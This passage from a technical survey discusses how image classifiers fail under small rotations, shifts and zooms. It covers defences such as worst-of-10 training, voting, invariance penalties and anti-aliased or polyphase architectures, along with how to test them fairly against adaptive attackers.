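A defender can also change how the network is used without changing its training. Engstrom and colleagues made several copies of each input image, randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image size. The network labelled every copy, and the system output the most common label.

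Voting helps when the transformations that fool the network are isolated. Suppose an attacker finds an angle at which the network is wrong, but the network is right on 80% of the slightly different versions nearby. If the system votes over nine of these versions, wrong labels outnumber the correct one only about 2% of the time. To defeat the vote reliably, the attacker needs a transformation where the network is also wrong on most of the nearby versions.

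The table shows worst-case accuracy with and without the vote.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no vote | CIFAR-10, vote | ImageNet, no vote | ImageNet, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.80% | 7.85% | 31.42% | 40.21% |
| Random augmentation | 58.90% | 69.65% | 32.90% | 44.46% |
| Random augmentation, wider range | 61.69% | 76.54% | 33.86% | 46.98% |
| Worst-of-10 | 69.17% | 77.33% | 52.76% | 56.45% |
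| Worst-of-10, wider range | 71.15% | 81.52% | 50.23% | 56.23% |

Voting and wide-range training work well together. If the attacker rotates an image by 30 degrees and voting rotates it by another 15, the network has to label it at 45 degrees, well outside the range that the narrower training covered. On digits, voting raised the worst-case accuracy of the network with wide training from 97.88% to 98.47%, but slightly lowered that of the network with narrow worst-of-10 training, from 97.32% to 96.95%.

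Voting needs no retraining, but it multiplies the computation for every image by the number of copies. It can also reduce the accuracy of a network that has never trained on rotated images. On clean photos, the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 92.62% to 80.37%, while the worst-of-10 ImageNet network's accuracy fell only from 76.14% to 74.92%.

### Why the choice of attack matters

All of these figures depend on the grid search. Engstrom and colleagues also tested the randomly augmented ImageNet network with weaker attacks. The worst-of-10 attack left an accuracy of 50.62%, compared with 32.90% under the grid search. The gradient attack was far too weak, as it was against the standard network. It left an accuracy of 66.05%, marginally above the network's clean accuracy, so anyone using only that attack could have wrongly concluded that random augmentation had solved the problem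 completely.

The cause is again that the gradient attack gets stuck at one of the loss's many local maxima. For pixel perturbations this hardly matters, because the peaks tend to be about equally high. For rotations and shifts, many peaks are low, and the network may still give the correct label there. On digits, the loss had fewer peaks but also large flat regions where the gradient gives almost no direction to follow.

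The same weakness appeared in a much newer system, which helps to land an aircraft. Its neural network, YOLOv8-Pose, finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) attacked this system by rotating the image by up to 30 degrees, as if the aircraft were banking, and counted an attack as successful if the estimated position was wrong by more than a kilometre. Gradient attacks often did worse than random sampling.

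Theau and Ducoffe used a search method called DIRECT instead. It divides the range of angles into intervals and keeps splitting those that could still contain the worst angle, given some limit on how quickly the error can change with the angle. Within ten rounds it ruled out more than 80% of the search range. The method does not cover shifts, because a shift can make the software switch to a different detected object, which makes the error jump.

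A more reliable search for the worst transformation could in principle improve training as well as testing, and Engstrom and colleagues expected it to raise worst-case accuracy further. Theau and Ducoffe tested only attacks and did not train a defended network.

#### Black corners and mirrored corners

Engstrom and colleagues found that a network's robustness can also depend on software details used in training, such as filling the corners of a rotated photo with black. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on random transformations with black corners had a worst-case accuracy of 59.87% when the attack also used black corners, but 40.55% when the attack filled them with a mirror image of the photo's edge. A network trained with mirrored corners had a worst-case accuracy of 53.95% against mirrored corners and 41.46% against black ones.

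The attacker can do this with the same angles and shifts by changing only how the corners are filled. Alternating between black and mirrored fill during training fixed most of the problem, giving 56.95% accuracy against black corners and 52.60% against mirrored ones. If a real camera turned, the corners would show more of the scene, but Engstrom and colleagues did not test this case.

### Penalising changes in the output

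The training methods so far only require the right label for a transformed image. A network can meet that requirement while its confidence drops from 95% on the upright photo to 55% on the rotated one, where a slightly different angle might tip it over. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a penalty that also pushes the two outputs to be the same:

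$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{t \in S} L\big(f_w(T(x;t)), y\big) + \lambda \, \max_{t \in S} D\big(f_w(T(x;t)),\, f_w(x)\big) \Big].$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. One of their choices for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. Unlike the loss, the penalty does not involve the correct label. It depends only on whether the outputs are consistent, so it directly pushes the model towards invariance within the attack range.

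Yang and colleagues used the same attack range and the same grid of 775 transformations as Engstrom and colleagues. They tested CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, clean | SVHN, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
| Random augmentation | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
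| Random augmentation with penalty | 89.47% | 73.22% | 96.23% | 90.92% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| Worst-of-10 with penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |

The rows without the penalty are close to the earlier CIFAR-10 results, where random augmentation reached 58.90% and worst-of-10 training reached 69.17%. More than one experiment therefore supports the advantage of worst-of-10 training on CIFAR-10.

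With worst-of-10 training, the penalty removed 22% of the remaining worst-case errors on CIFAR-10. The result for random augmentation is more useful to a defender with little computing power, because training on one random copy with the penalty did slightly better than training on the worst of ten copies without it and took a fraction of the computation. In a closely related version of the method, searching twenty candidates instead of ten during training raised worst-case accuracy only from 77.34% to 77.52% and took about three times as long.

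The comparison slightly favours the penalty, because Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using worst-case accuracy on the test images. Researchers normally use separate images for this choice. The bias is probably small, since the penalty helped over a wide range of $\lambda$.

They also checked whether 775 transformations are enough by repeating some tests with 7,500. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a network with worst-of-10 training fell from 70.35% to 68.28%, and that of a network that also had a penalty fell from 75.89% to 74.58%. The drops are modest, and the network with the penalty is still more accurate. However, the published worst-case figures are somewhat too high, and an attacker who can make more queries will find more errors.

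#### Accuracy on untransformed images

Training against pixel perturbations usually lowers clean accuracy, but Yang and colleagues prove that geometric training need not. If rotating or shifting an image within the allowed range never changes how likely each label is, a network that minimises the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss. The proof assumes unlimited training data and a network flexible enough to represent every function whose output stays the same under these rotations and shifts.

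Their experiments only partly fit the theorem. Worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised clean accuracy from 95.48% to 96.13% on SVHN, where house numbers naturally appear at various angles, but lowered it from 92.11% to 90.41% on CIFAR-10. When data and network size are limited, learning to handle rotations that rarely occur in the photos seems to slightly reduce accuracy on the rotations that do occur.

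#### A weak attack that works well in training

Yang and colleagues confirmed that following the gradient is a poor way to attack. A CIFAR-10 network they had trained on transformations found by following the gradient kept 89.87% accuracy under the gradient attack but only 69.74% under the grid search.

Among the penalty methods, training on transformations found by following the gradient for five steps gave the best CIFAR-10 result, 78.93%. On CIFAR-100, which has small photos in 100 categories, the same search with a similar penalty reached 52.58%, compared with 38.21% for worst-of-10 training without a penalty and 5.09% for standard training.

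A possible reason is that training, unlike an attack, does not have to find an error on a particular photo right away. Each CIFAR-10 photo came up about a hundred times during training, with a new random starting point each time, so a search that gets stuck at different peaks may still cover much of the range. Yang and colleagues do not establish the cause, and without a penalty the gradient search was no better than worst-of-10.

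### Fine-tuning on the smallest fooling transformations

In *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) had already used gradients in training, but to find the smallest transformation that changes the label. At each step, their algorithm, ManiFool, computes the pixel change that would bring the network closest to another label, keeps only the part that a geometric transformation can produce, and applies the corresponding transformation. It repeats this until the label changes.

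One invariance score measures how large a transformation has to be to fool a network. The size of a transformation is the total change in pixel values as the image is gradually transformed, divided by a measure of the image's overall brightness. The score is the average size over many images, and higher is better.

Kanbak and colleagues took ResNet-18, an 18-layer network already trained on CIFAR-10, and trained it further on images transformed by ManiFool. The transformations were affine, so they could include zoom, slanting, rotation and shift. One extra pass over the data raised the invariance score from 1.13 to 1.78. A pass over randomly transformed images of similar difficulty raised it to 1.55, and a pass over the original images left it at 1.10. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6%.

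The extra training on hard cases also helped against random transformations. At one fairly large transformation size, the share of images whose label changed fell by more than 20%. Worst-of-10 training later improved results on random transformations on ImageNet too.

The invariance scores are less convincing as evidence about a determined attacker. Kanbak and colleagues measured them with the same gradient search they had used to produce the training images. If the search gets stuck, it misses smaller fooling transformations and the score comes out too high. When they compared it with an exhaustive search on digits, it overestimated the score by 1% to 9%. But that comparison used an undefended network with two convolutional layers, and there is no such check on the fine-tuned ResNet-18. Engstrom and colleagues judged this fine-tuning less effective than worst-of-10 training and blamed the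 gradient search.

Fine-tuning still has the practical advantage that a defender can apply it to an existing network instead of training a new one from scratch. Kanbak and colleagues needed at most five extra passes over the data.

### Twenty-four transformations at once

An attacker can use a transformation that the defender did not train on. *Beyond Lp Norms*, which Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang presented at the military communications conference MILCOM in 2021, tests 24 transformations in five groups: geometry, noise, blur, brightness and contrast, and simulated weather. The eight geometric ones include shifts, rotations, changes of perspective and scaling, so the attacks now cover zoom.

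They trained a separate ResNet-50 on ImageNet for each transformation, using random augmentation, and tested every network against worst-of-50 attacks with each of the 24 transformations. On average, training on a geometric transformation raised worst-case accuracy against that transformation by 27.8 points.

Much less of the gain carried over to other transformations. The table shows the average change in worst-case accuracy, in percentage points, against transformations the network had not trained on. Where the training and attack transformations belong to the same group, the average covers only the other members of that group.

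| Trained on one kind of | Geometric attacks | Noise attacks | Blur attacks | Brightness and contrast attacks | Weather attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | +10 | +2 | +4 | −2 | 0 |
| Noise | 0 | +6 | +3 | −4 | 0 |
| Blur | −1 | +3 | +8 | −6 | 0 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0 | 0 | 0 | +20 | 0 |
| Weather | −2 | +2 | −1 | −3 | +9 |

Training on one geometric transformation gave about a third as much protection against other geometric transformations as against the one used in training. A network trained on rotations should cope with zoom somewhat better than one without such training, but far worse than one trained on zoom. Training on noise, blur or weather gave no protection against geometric attacks.

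Sehwag and colleagues trained a single network on all 24 transformations, picking one at random for each image at each step. Average worst-case accuracy over the 24 attacks rose from 21.4% to 50.0%, and clean accuracy from 68.4% to 71.8%.

They conclude that one network can learn to resist all the attacks almost as well as separate networks can. This holds for noise and blur, but against geometric attacks the single network gained 21.0 points, about 7 fewer than the specialised networks. Its worst-case accuracy against them was probably around 42%. The paper's text appears to swap the dataset labels on its two lists of starting accuracies, since only the list labelled as the smaller dataset averages ImageNet's 21.4%.

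Sehwag and colleagues also compared the defence with a weak baseline, a network trained without any augmentation, not even random crops. Engstrom and colleagues found that just leaving out random crops lowered worst-case accuracy on ImageNet from 31.42% to 16.52%. A network with ordinary training would have started from a higher accuracy, so part of the reported gain is robustness that most networks already have.

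#### Whether one random transformation is enough

Sehwag and colleagues chose random augmentation because they found it worked as well as worst-of-10 training and took a sixth of the computation. Their finding seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results above, where worst-of-10 training was clearly better.

Their comparison used ResNet-18 and a ten-category subset of ImageNet. The small number of categories can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 also has ten. The attacks are probably part of it, since each uses one type of transformation, while Engstrom and colleagues let the attacker combine rotations with shifts. When their attacker could only rotate images, the lead of worst-of-10 training on CIFAR-10 shrank from about ten points to five and a half. Fifty random tries are also more likely than a grid of 775 to miss the rare errors that worst-of-10 training is meant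 to remove.

A defender who mainly worries about natural variation, or about an attacker with few attempts, can reasonably start with random augmentation and a penalty for outputs that change when the image is transformed, which adds little overhead. Against an attacker who can submit hundreds of versions of an image, the evidence favours also searching for hard transformations during training.

### Tests on newer networks

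Most of these experiments used ResNets on small images, but newer designs have not solved the problem. DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on photos without labels, was the most accurate model in *Lost in Translation* (2024), yet its robustness was below 63% when the attacker could shift the image by a single pixel. The test moves the crop window within a larger photo, so the shift brings in real content at the edge instead of black pixels. In a similar test in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), the plain vision transformer lost more accuracy than the other standard transformers.

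*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) presents a method related to the penalty method that compares the parts of the image the network relies on. It divides a photo into regions and searches for a small set that is enough to produce the network's label. It then transforms the photo and trains the network to rely on the same regions in their new positions. The reasoning is that a label is fragile if the network relies on the milk can in one version and the table in the other, even when it gives both versions the same label.

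On ImageNet, average accuracy on transformed photos rose only slightly, by 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 points for ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network, while clean accuracy fell by up to 0.30 points. By comparison, worst-of-10 training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on random rotations and shifts by almost ten points, although the transformations and starting networks differ. The 2026 figures are averages, which are a poor measure of worst-case accuracy.

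No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated worst-of-10 training on a vision transformer and measured the result with a grid search over rotations and shifts. The extra computation should be manageable for fine-tuning, since even a sixfold increase would apply to only a few passes over the data. The 52.76% on ImageNet comes from one ResNet-50, and it is uncertain how much of the 21-point gain would remain in a network that starts out better trained.

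## Networks designed to be unaffected by shifts, rotations and zooms

A designer can try to build a network whose output cannot change when the image shifts, instead of training one on transformed images. Several designs achieve this exactly, but only for circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other. Real cameras do not produce circular shifts, but the best designs are still more stable than ordinary networks when a camera moves slightly. Their guarantees do not cover rotation or zoom.

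### Why convolution alone is not enough

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and at each position a filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it. If the image shifts by one pixel, the filter's results shift by one pixel too, a property called equivariance. Many networks then average each filter's results over the whole image. Because an average does not depend on where the values are, the label should not depend on where the object is.

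In practice, shifting an image can change a network's output because networks downsample. To save computation, they keep only every second value at several points along the way. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, shows the effect on a row of eight numbers: 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling, a common way to downsample, takes the larger value in each pair of neighbours and keeps every second result. If the row wraps around at the end, the larger values are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and keeping every second one leaves 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row first shifts by one place, the network keeps the other four values, which are 1, 1, 1, 1. The average rises from 0.5 to 1, although the pattern is the same.

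A shift of two places would have been harmless, because the network would have kept the same values. But each further downsampling step doubles the shift needed. VGG has five such steps, so it is exactly invariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is one shift in 1,024.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often moving a photo by one pixel changed a network's top label, using 1,000 ImageNet photos. In newer networks, the label changed about 30% of the time when they shrank the photo to about 100 pixels and placed it in a black frame, and about 10% of the time when the photo nearly filled the frame. They did not search for shifts that would change the label, so an attacker who could choose the shift would succeed more often.

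Azulay and Weiss found that training on random crops had taught the networks to ignore small shifts only in photos that resembled the training photos. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of a typical close-up of a dog's face, but it changed the label of unusual photos up to 30% of the time.

One solution is not to downsample at all. Azulay and Weiss built a small network this way, and on CIFAR-10 it was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as the ordinary version, at around 80%. On larger images the computation becomes prohibitive. Zhang puts it at 256 times the usual amount for the deepest block of VGG.

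### Blurring before downsampling

Zhang's remedy is to blur the values before discarding half of them. Replacing each value in the row 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 with a weighted average of itself (weight ½) and its two neighbours (¼ each) gives 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. The network now keeps either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or, after the shift, four values of 0.75, and both sets average 0.75.

Blurring works because it removes detail too fine for the remaining values to represent. Without it, fine detail turns into a false coarse pattern, an effect called aliasing. The same effect makes wheels seem to turn backwards in films.

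The next layer can undo the benefit. Most networks use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If a layer subtracts 0.8 from each value and then applies ReLU, the values 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 become 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2, while the four values of 0.75 all become 0. The averages then differ again. Azulay and Weiss give a similar example and show that even a perfect blur would not prevent the problem.

Blurring therefore makes a network more stable without guaranteeing invariance. Zhang measured consistency, the share of photos that get the same label at two random positions. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the strongest blur raised consistency from 89.20% to 91.31%. Accuracy also rose, from 76.16% to 77.04%, even though blurring removes information. The blurred network's label also changed slightly less often between successive frames of clips in which a photo gradually changed size (9.45% of the time instead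 of 11.32%) or rotated (5.67% instead of 6.79%).

None of the ImageNet results involve shifts or changes chosen to fool the network. On CIFAR-10, however, Zhang tested an attacker who could try as many as all 1,024 circular shifts of a photo. A network with strong blur and no training on shifted images withstood this attack better than an unblurred network trained on them.

Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks and found that shifting a shrunken photo by one pixel still changed the label about 15% of the time. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, a 2020 paper, refines Zhang's method by letting the network set the blur separately for each part of the image, but ReLU can still undo the blur's effect.

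### Choosing which values to keep

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) solves the problem without blurring. In the row 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the network can keep either 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1. A one-place shift only swaps the two options. The network always keeps the option with the larger sum of squares, so it keeps 1, 1, 1, 1 before and after the shift.

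An image has four options, because the network can start from an even or odd row and an even or odd column. If $y_{ij}$ is the smaller image that starts at row $i$ and column $j$, the method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps

$$y_{i^*j^*}, \qquad (i^*, j^*) = \arg\max_{i,j \in \{0,1\}} \|y_{ij}\|_2,$$

where $\|y_{ij}\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. The values it keeps are identical before and after the shift, apart from their position, so ReLU treats them identically too. With a final average over all positions, the whole network is exactly invariant to circular shifts by whole pixels, even before training. The only exceptions are ties between options, which are very rare.

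On ImageNet, Chaman and Dokmanić's method raised ResNet-18's consistency under circular shifts from 80.39% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.88% to 67.05%. They tested random shifts, but an attacker searching all circular whole-pixel shifts would also find none that changes the network's prediction.

The advantage shrinks when the shifts are not circular. The table shows the consistency of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under circular shifts and under shifts that push part of the photo out of the frame and fill the gap with black pixels.

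| Downsampling method | Circular shifts | Shifts out of the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.88% | 90.81% |
| Strong blur | 98.19% | 95.13% |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 100% | 95.12% |
| Both | 100% | 96.25% |

When a shift doesn't wrap pixels around to the opposite edge, adaptive polyphase sampling is no better than blurring. The shift brings new pixels in at the edge, which change the values nearby, and each layer spreads the difference further into the image.

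A consistent network can also be wrong. On upside-down photos, the network with adaptive polyphase sampling stayed 100% consistent, while a network trained on random shifts fell to 84.94%, but their accuracies were nearly the same, at 44.79% and 44.97%. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) gives the extreme example of a network that always outputs zeros, which is invariant but useless. The paper's method trains the rule for choosing among the four options instead of fixing it in advance.

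### Shifts by a fraction of a pixel

When a camera moves, the image rarely shifts by a whole number of pixels. If software shrinks a photo from 4,000 pixels wide to 224, a shift of one camera pixel becomes about an eighteenth of a pixel in the network's input. All four polyphase options then contain new values, and the guarantee no longer applies.

*Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) extends the guarantee to fractional shifts. Its network applies an ideal blur before nearly every downsampling step and replaces the usual nonlinear operation with a quadratic, $a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2$. ReLU's sharp corner can create arbitrarily fine detail, but squaring a pattern at most doubles its highest frequency. If the network temporarily doubles the resolution before squaring and blurs afterwards, no aliasing occurs. The guarantee still requires circular shifts and assumes an ideal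 form of interpolation that cameras do not match exactly.

*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) applies the idea to vision transformers. In an ordinary vision transformer, a small shift moves content from one patch into the next, which changes the comparisons between patches. This design instead multiplies pairs of feature maps position by position and adds up the products over the whole image. A circular shift moves both maps together, so the sum stays the same. The network's invariance is only approximate because it keeps a standard nonlinear operation. A quadratic one reduced accuracy too much.

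This design was tested against an attacker who searched through 169 circular shifts of every ImageNet photo. The shifts went up to 6 pixels in each direction on the whole-pixel grid and up to 3 on the half-pixel grid. The table shows accuracy and training time for three versions of the same transformer.

| Version | Clean | Worst case, whole pixels | Worst case, half pixels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
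| Standard | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

The standard transformer loses 11 points under the attack, while the alias-free version loses less than one but takes seven times as long to train. Adaptive polyphase sampling does fairly well against half-pixel shifts, but this test is easy for it. Whole-pixel shifts make no difference to it, so the 169 half-pixel shifts amount to only four different cases. Testing on a finer grid would probably reveal more errors.

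### Shifts from a real camera

The crop-window test in *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) is closer to what a real camera does. It uses 1,000 ImageNet photos, selected so that the object stays fully visible, and lets an attacker choose the worst shift up to a given size. The table shows the share of photos whose label no such shift could change.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Label unchanged, up to 1 pixel | Label unchanged, up to 9 pixels |
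|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.74% | 86.45% | 69.78% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.29% | 89.79% | 75.18% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47% | 94.35% | 85.65% |
| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 93.45% | 84.16% |
| Alias-free convnet | 74.91% | 97.28% | 87.67% |

The earlier figure of under 63% for DINOv2's robustness to one-pixel shifts comes from a stricter test, which checks whether the network's internal description of the shifted photo is still closest to that of the original among 1,300 photos in the same category. This matters for systems that search for similar images, but a classifier's internal description can change without changing the label.

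The alias-free convnet has the most stable labels in the table, even though its guarantee does not cover these shifts. It is also the least accurate network. DINOv2 labels 84.11% of photos correctly and changes its label on 6.55% under the one-pixel attack. If both figures hold for the same photos, DINOv2 still labels at least 77.5% of them correctly under attack, which is more than the alias-free convnet does without an attack. For shifts of up to 9 pixels, the figures are not enough to tell which network would do better.

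*Alias-Free ViT* tests transformers against a similar attack, with crop shifts of up to 6 pixels. The alias-free version was more accurate than the standard version, the polyphase version and three other transformers, but it too lost accuracy as the shifts grew.

### Estimating the transformation and undoing it

A system can also bring every image into a standard position before classifying it. Shifman and Weiss do this for shifts. Their method scores every possible 140-by-140 crop of the image with a fixed formula and classifies only the highest-scoring crop. The formula has to pick the same crop after the camera moves, but it doesn't have to find the object.

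A 224-pixel image contains 85 × 85 such crops. If the camera can shift by up to one pixel in any direction, 87 × 87 crops could appear in the frame, and 83 × 83 of them stay in it whatever the shift. If every crop is equally likely to have the highest score, the system picks the same crop every time with a probability of at least $(83/87)^2$, or 91%. For shifts of up to 9 pixels, the bound drops to 42%.

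The measured results are better than the bound, because a good classifier often gives two different crops the same label. With a random scoring formula, DINOv2's label stayed the same under every one-pixel shift for 98.68% of photos, up from 93.45%, and under every shift of up to 9 pixels for 89.88%, up from 84.16%. Accuracy fell from 84.11% to 82.66%, and the network needed no retraining. But the bound is an average over photos, so an attacker who knows the formula can pick photos whose best crop lies near the edge. The method also handles only whole-pixel shifts.

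Spatial transformers apply the same idea to rotation and zoom. A small network estimates the angle, position and scale of the object, and the system resamples the image to undo them before classifying it. The small network and the classifier learn together from the labelled photos. But nothing ensures that turning the photo by 20 degrees changes the estimate by exactly 20 degrees, so an attacker can search for angles at which the estimate is wrong.

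Learned canonicalisation closes this gap by using an equivariant network to estimate the photo's rotation. If the estimate always turns with the photo, undoing the estimated rotation always produces the same upright image, which can be passed to any classifier. This guarantee holds only to the extent that the estimating network is equivariant.

### Layers for rotation and zoom

A layer can be equivariant to quarter turns if it applies every filter in four orientations. Turning the image by 90 degrees then rotates the four sets of results and changes their order, so the average over all sets and positions stays the same. This is exact if the downsampling is also equivariant, because a quarter turn maps a square grid of pixels onto itself.

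Engstrom and colleagues' attack rotates images by at most 30 degrees, so the guarantee, which covers only quarter turns, applies to none of its rotations. A designer can add more orientations, say one every 15 degrees, but the filters then need interpolation, which makes the equivariance approximate. Rotating the photo also changes its corners.

For zoom, a layer can apply each filter at several sizes. Doubling an object's size then moves the response from one filter size to the next, up to the largest size available. No useful classifier can be exactly invariant over Hu and Shi's whole zoom range, because no layer can restore what a zoomed image has lost. Equivariant layers can still help a network recognise an object at a new size if enough of it remains visible. To measure how much these layers help against an attacker, a tester would have to search the angles and sizes between those built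 into them.

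## Attackers who know the defence

Training on hard rotations and shifts keeps much of its benefit when an adaptive attacker searches the defended network for new errors. Defences that randomly transform each image to disrupt pixel perturbations have done far worse, with one falling from 71% accuracy to 6% when researchers improved the attack. An attacker can also combine a small rotation with a little pixel noise, which fools even networks trained against both.

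### What a fair test requires

To test a defence against geometric attacks fairly, a tester has to do several things that many papers leave out:

- Search the defended system itself, afresh for every photo.
- Search finely enough to find errors that lie between the points of a coarse grid.
- Cover the range of transformations that the attacker or the camera can produce in use, even if it is wider than the range used in training.
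- Submit the same image repeatedly if the defence makes random choices, since one answer says little about the next.
- Try transformations that the defence leaves out.

Doing these things carelessly can be as bad as skipping them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a study that re-attacked published defences, concludes that subtle differences in how a tester programs an attack can decide whether it works.

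### How many transformations a search can cover

A grid search is practical for rotation and shift, which have only three parameters, but each additional parameter multiplies the size of the grid. The table assumes ten values per parameter and a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second.

| Transformation | Parameters | Versions of each photo | Time per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift | 3 | 1,000 | 1 second |
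| Rotation, shift and zoom | 4 | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| Any affine transformation | 6 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| Any homography | 8 | 100 million | 28 hours |

A tester with 1,000 photos could search the first two grids in a few hours. The affine grid would take about twelve days on one computer, and the homography grid more than three years.

The attacker can also bend the image locally by moving each pixel a slightly different amount from its neighbours. This needs two numbers per pixel, or 100,352 for an image 224 pixels wide and high. A grid search cannot cover that many parameters, so the attacker has to follow the gradient or sample at random, and a failed attack is then much weaker evidence that the network is robust.

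*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) combines a six-parameter affine transformation with separate movements of each pixel and searches over both by following the gradient. Its plots of the loss around some images show a smoother surface than Engstrom and colleagues found for rotation and shift alone, which should make the gradient more useful. But a plot can show only a small part of such a high-dimensional space, and a comparison with grid search on the affine part would have been more convincing.

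A practical compromise is to start with a coarse grid, then search more finely around the points where the network is least confident in the correct label. This uses the extra queries where errors seem most likely, but it will miss an isolated error in a region where the network is otherwise confident.

### Errors inside the trained range

The standard grid of 775 transformations is finer for rotations than for shifts. If the points are evenly spaced from one end of the range to the other, the 31 angles are 2 degrees apart and, on ImageNet, the five shifts along each axis are 12 pixels apart.

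In a 224-pixel image, a rotation halfway between two grid angles puts content at the edge about 2 pixels from where the nearest grid angle would put it. A shift can be as far as 6 pixels from the nearest grid point in each direction. Six pixels is a large gap, since a well-chosen one-pixel shift changed ResNet50's label on about 14% of photos in the crop-window test described earlier.

Trying every whole-pixel shift up to 24 pixels in each direction, with the same 31 angles, would mean testing 49 × 49 × 31 = 74,431 versions of each photo. At 1,000 images a second, that is about 74 seconds per photo, or 21 hours for 1,000 photos. The search would still miss shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

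Yang and colleagues tested about ten times as many transformations as the standard grid contains, which lowered worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 by one or two percentage points. This suggests that the grid misses some errors but not most of them, at least on that dataset. The drop could be larger on ImageNet, whose grid skips over more pixels. Only a mathematical guarantee for the whole range of transformations could rule out errors between grid points.

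A gradient attack can overestimate robustness far more than a coarse grid does, as it did for Engstrom and colleagues' networks.

### Errors just outside the trained range

Direct measurements of accuracy just beyond the trained limits are hard to find. The voting experiments on CIFAR-10 give some indirect evidence, because the attack and the vote together could rotate a photo by up to 45 degrees.

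Widening the training range from 30 to 40 degrees, along with slightly larger shifts, raised worst-case accuracy without the vote by 2.0 points for worst-of-10 training and 2.8 points for random augmentation. With the vote, the gains were 4.2 and 6.9 points. The narrowly trained networks therefore probably get worse beyond 30 degrees, though these figures do not show how steeply.

A tester could measure the fall directly by searching from 30 to 35 degrees, then from 35 to 40, and reporting each result separately. The results would help a defender decide how much wider than the expected range to train, and would show how serious it is if a camera mount slips a few degrees further than expected.

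The attacker may also change something other than the angle, such as the zoom or the fill in the corners of a rotated photo, because training protects much less against changes it did not include.

*Training or Architecture?* (2021) proposes another way to bring every rotated input into a standard orientation. This can make a model exactly invariant to rotation for point clouds, which store objects as lists of coordinates in space, but rotating an image leaves small interpolation artefacts. An adaptive attacker would also try several interpolation methods and look for artefacts that change the estimated orientation.

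### When random geometry is the shield

Some defences use geometric transformations to stop pixel perturbations. The defender randomly shifts, rotates or zooms the image before classifying it, hoping to disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen pixel values. Results for these defences provide little evidence of whether a network withstands a rotation or a zoom, but they show how misleading a weak test of a randomised defence can be.

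The idea seems reasonable because ordinary pixel perturbations are fragile. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), a post on OpenAI's website, shows a perturbed photo of a cat that Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, labels a desktop computer. Enlarging the photo 1.002 times restores the correct label. On Inception's 299-pixel input, this zoom moves even the content at the edges by less than a third of a pixel.

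The post was a reply to a claim made a week earlier that self-driving cars would be hard to trick because they capture images at many scales and angles. Athalye made a perturbation that fooled the classifier at every scale he wanted, even when he changed only the cat's pixels. He then made one that also worked despite random rotations, shifts and noise.

#### Expectation over transformation

The method is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) describe in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. An ordinary pixel attack raises the probability of a wrong label $y'$ for one exact image. This attack raises it on average over many transformed copies:

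$$x^* = \arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim S}\Big[\log p_{y'}\big(T(x';t)\big) - \lambda\, d\big(T(x';t),\, T(x;t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the perturbed one, and $S$ now also gives the probability of each transformation. The function $d$ measures how different the two images look, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the attacker penalises visible changes.

At each step, the attacker applies a new random set of transformations to the current image, computes which small pixel changes would raise the wrong label's probability across the transformed copies, and makes those changes. The attacker does not need to predict the defender's random numbers, because the final perturbation works for most of the transformations the defender could draw.

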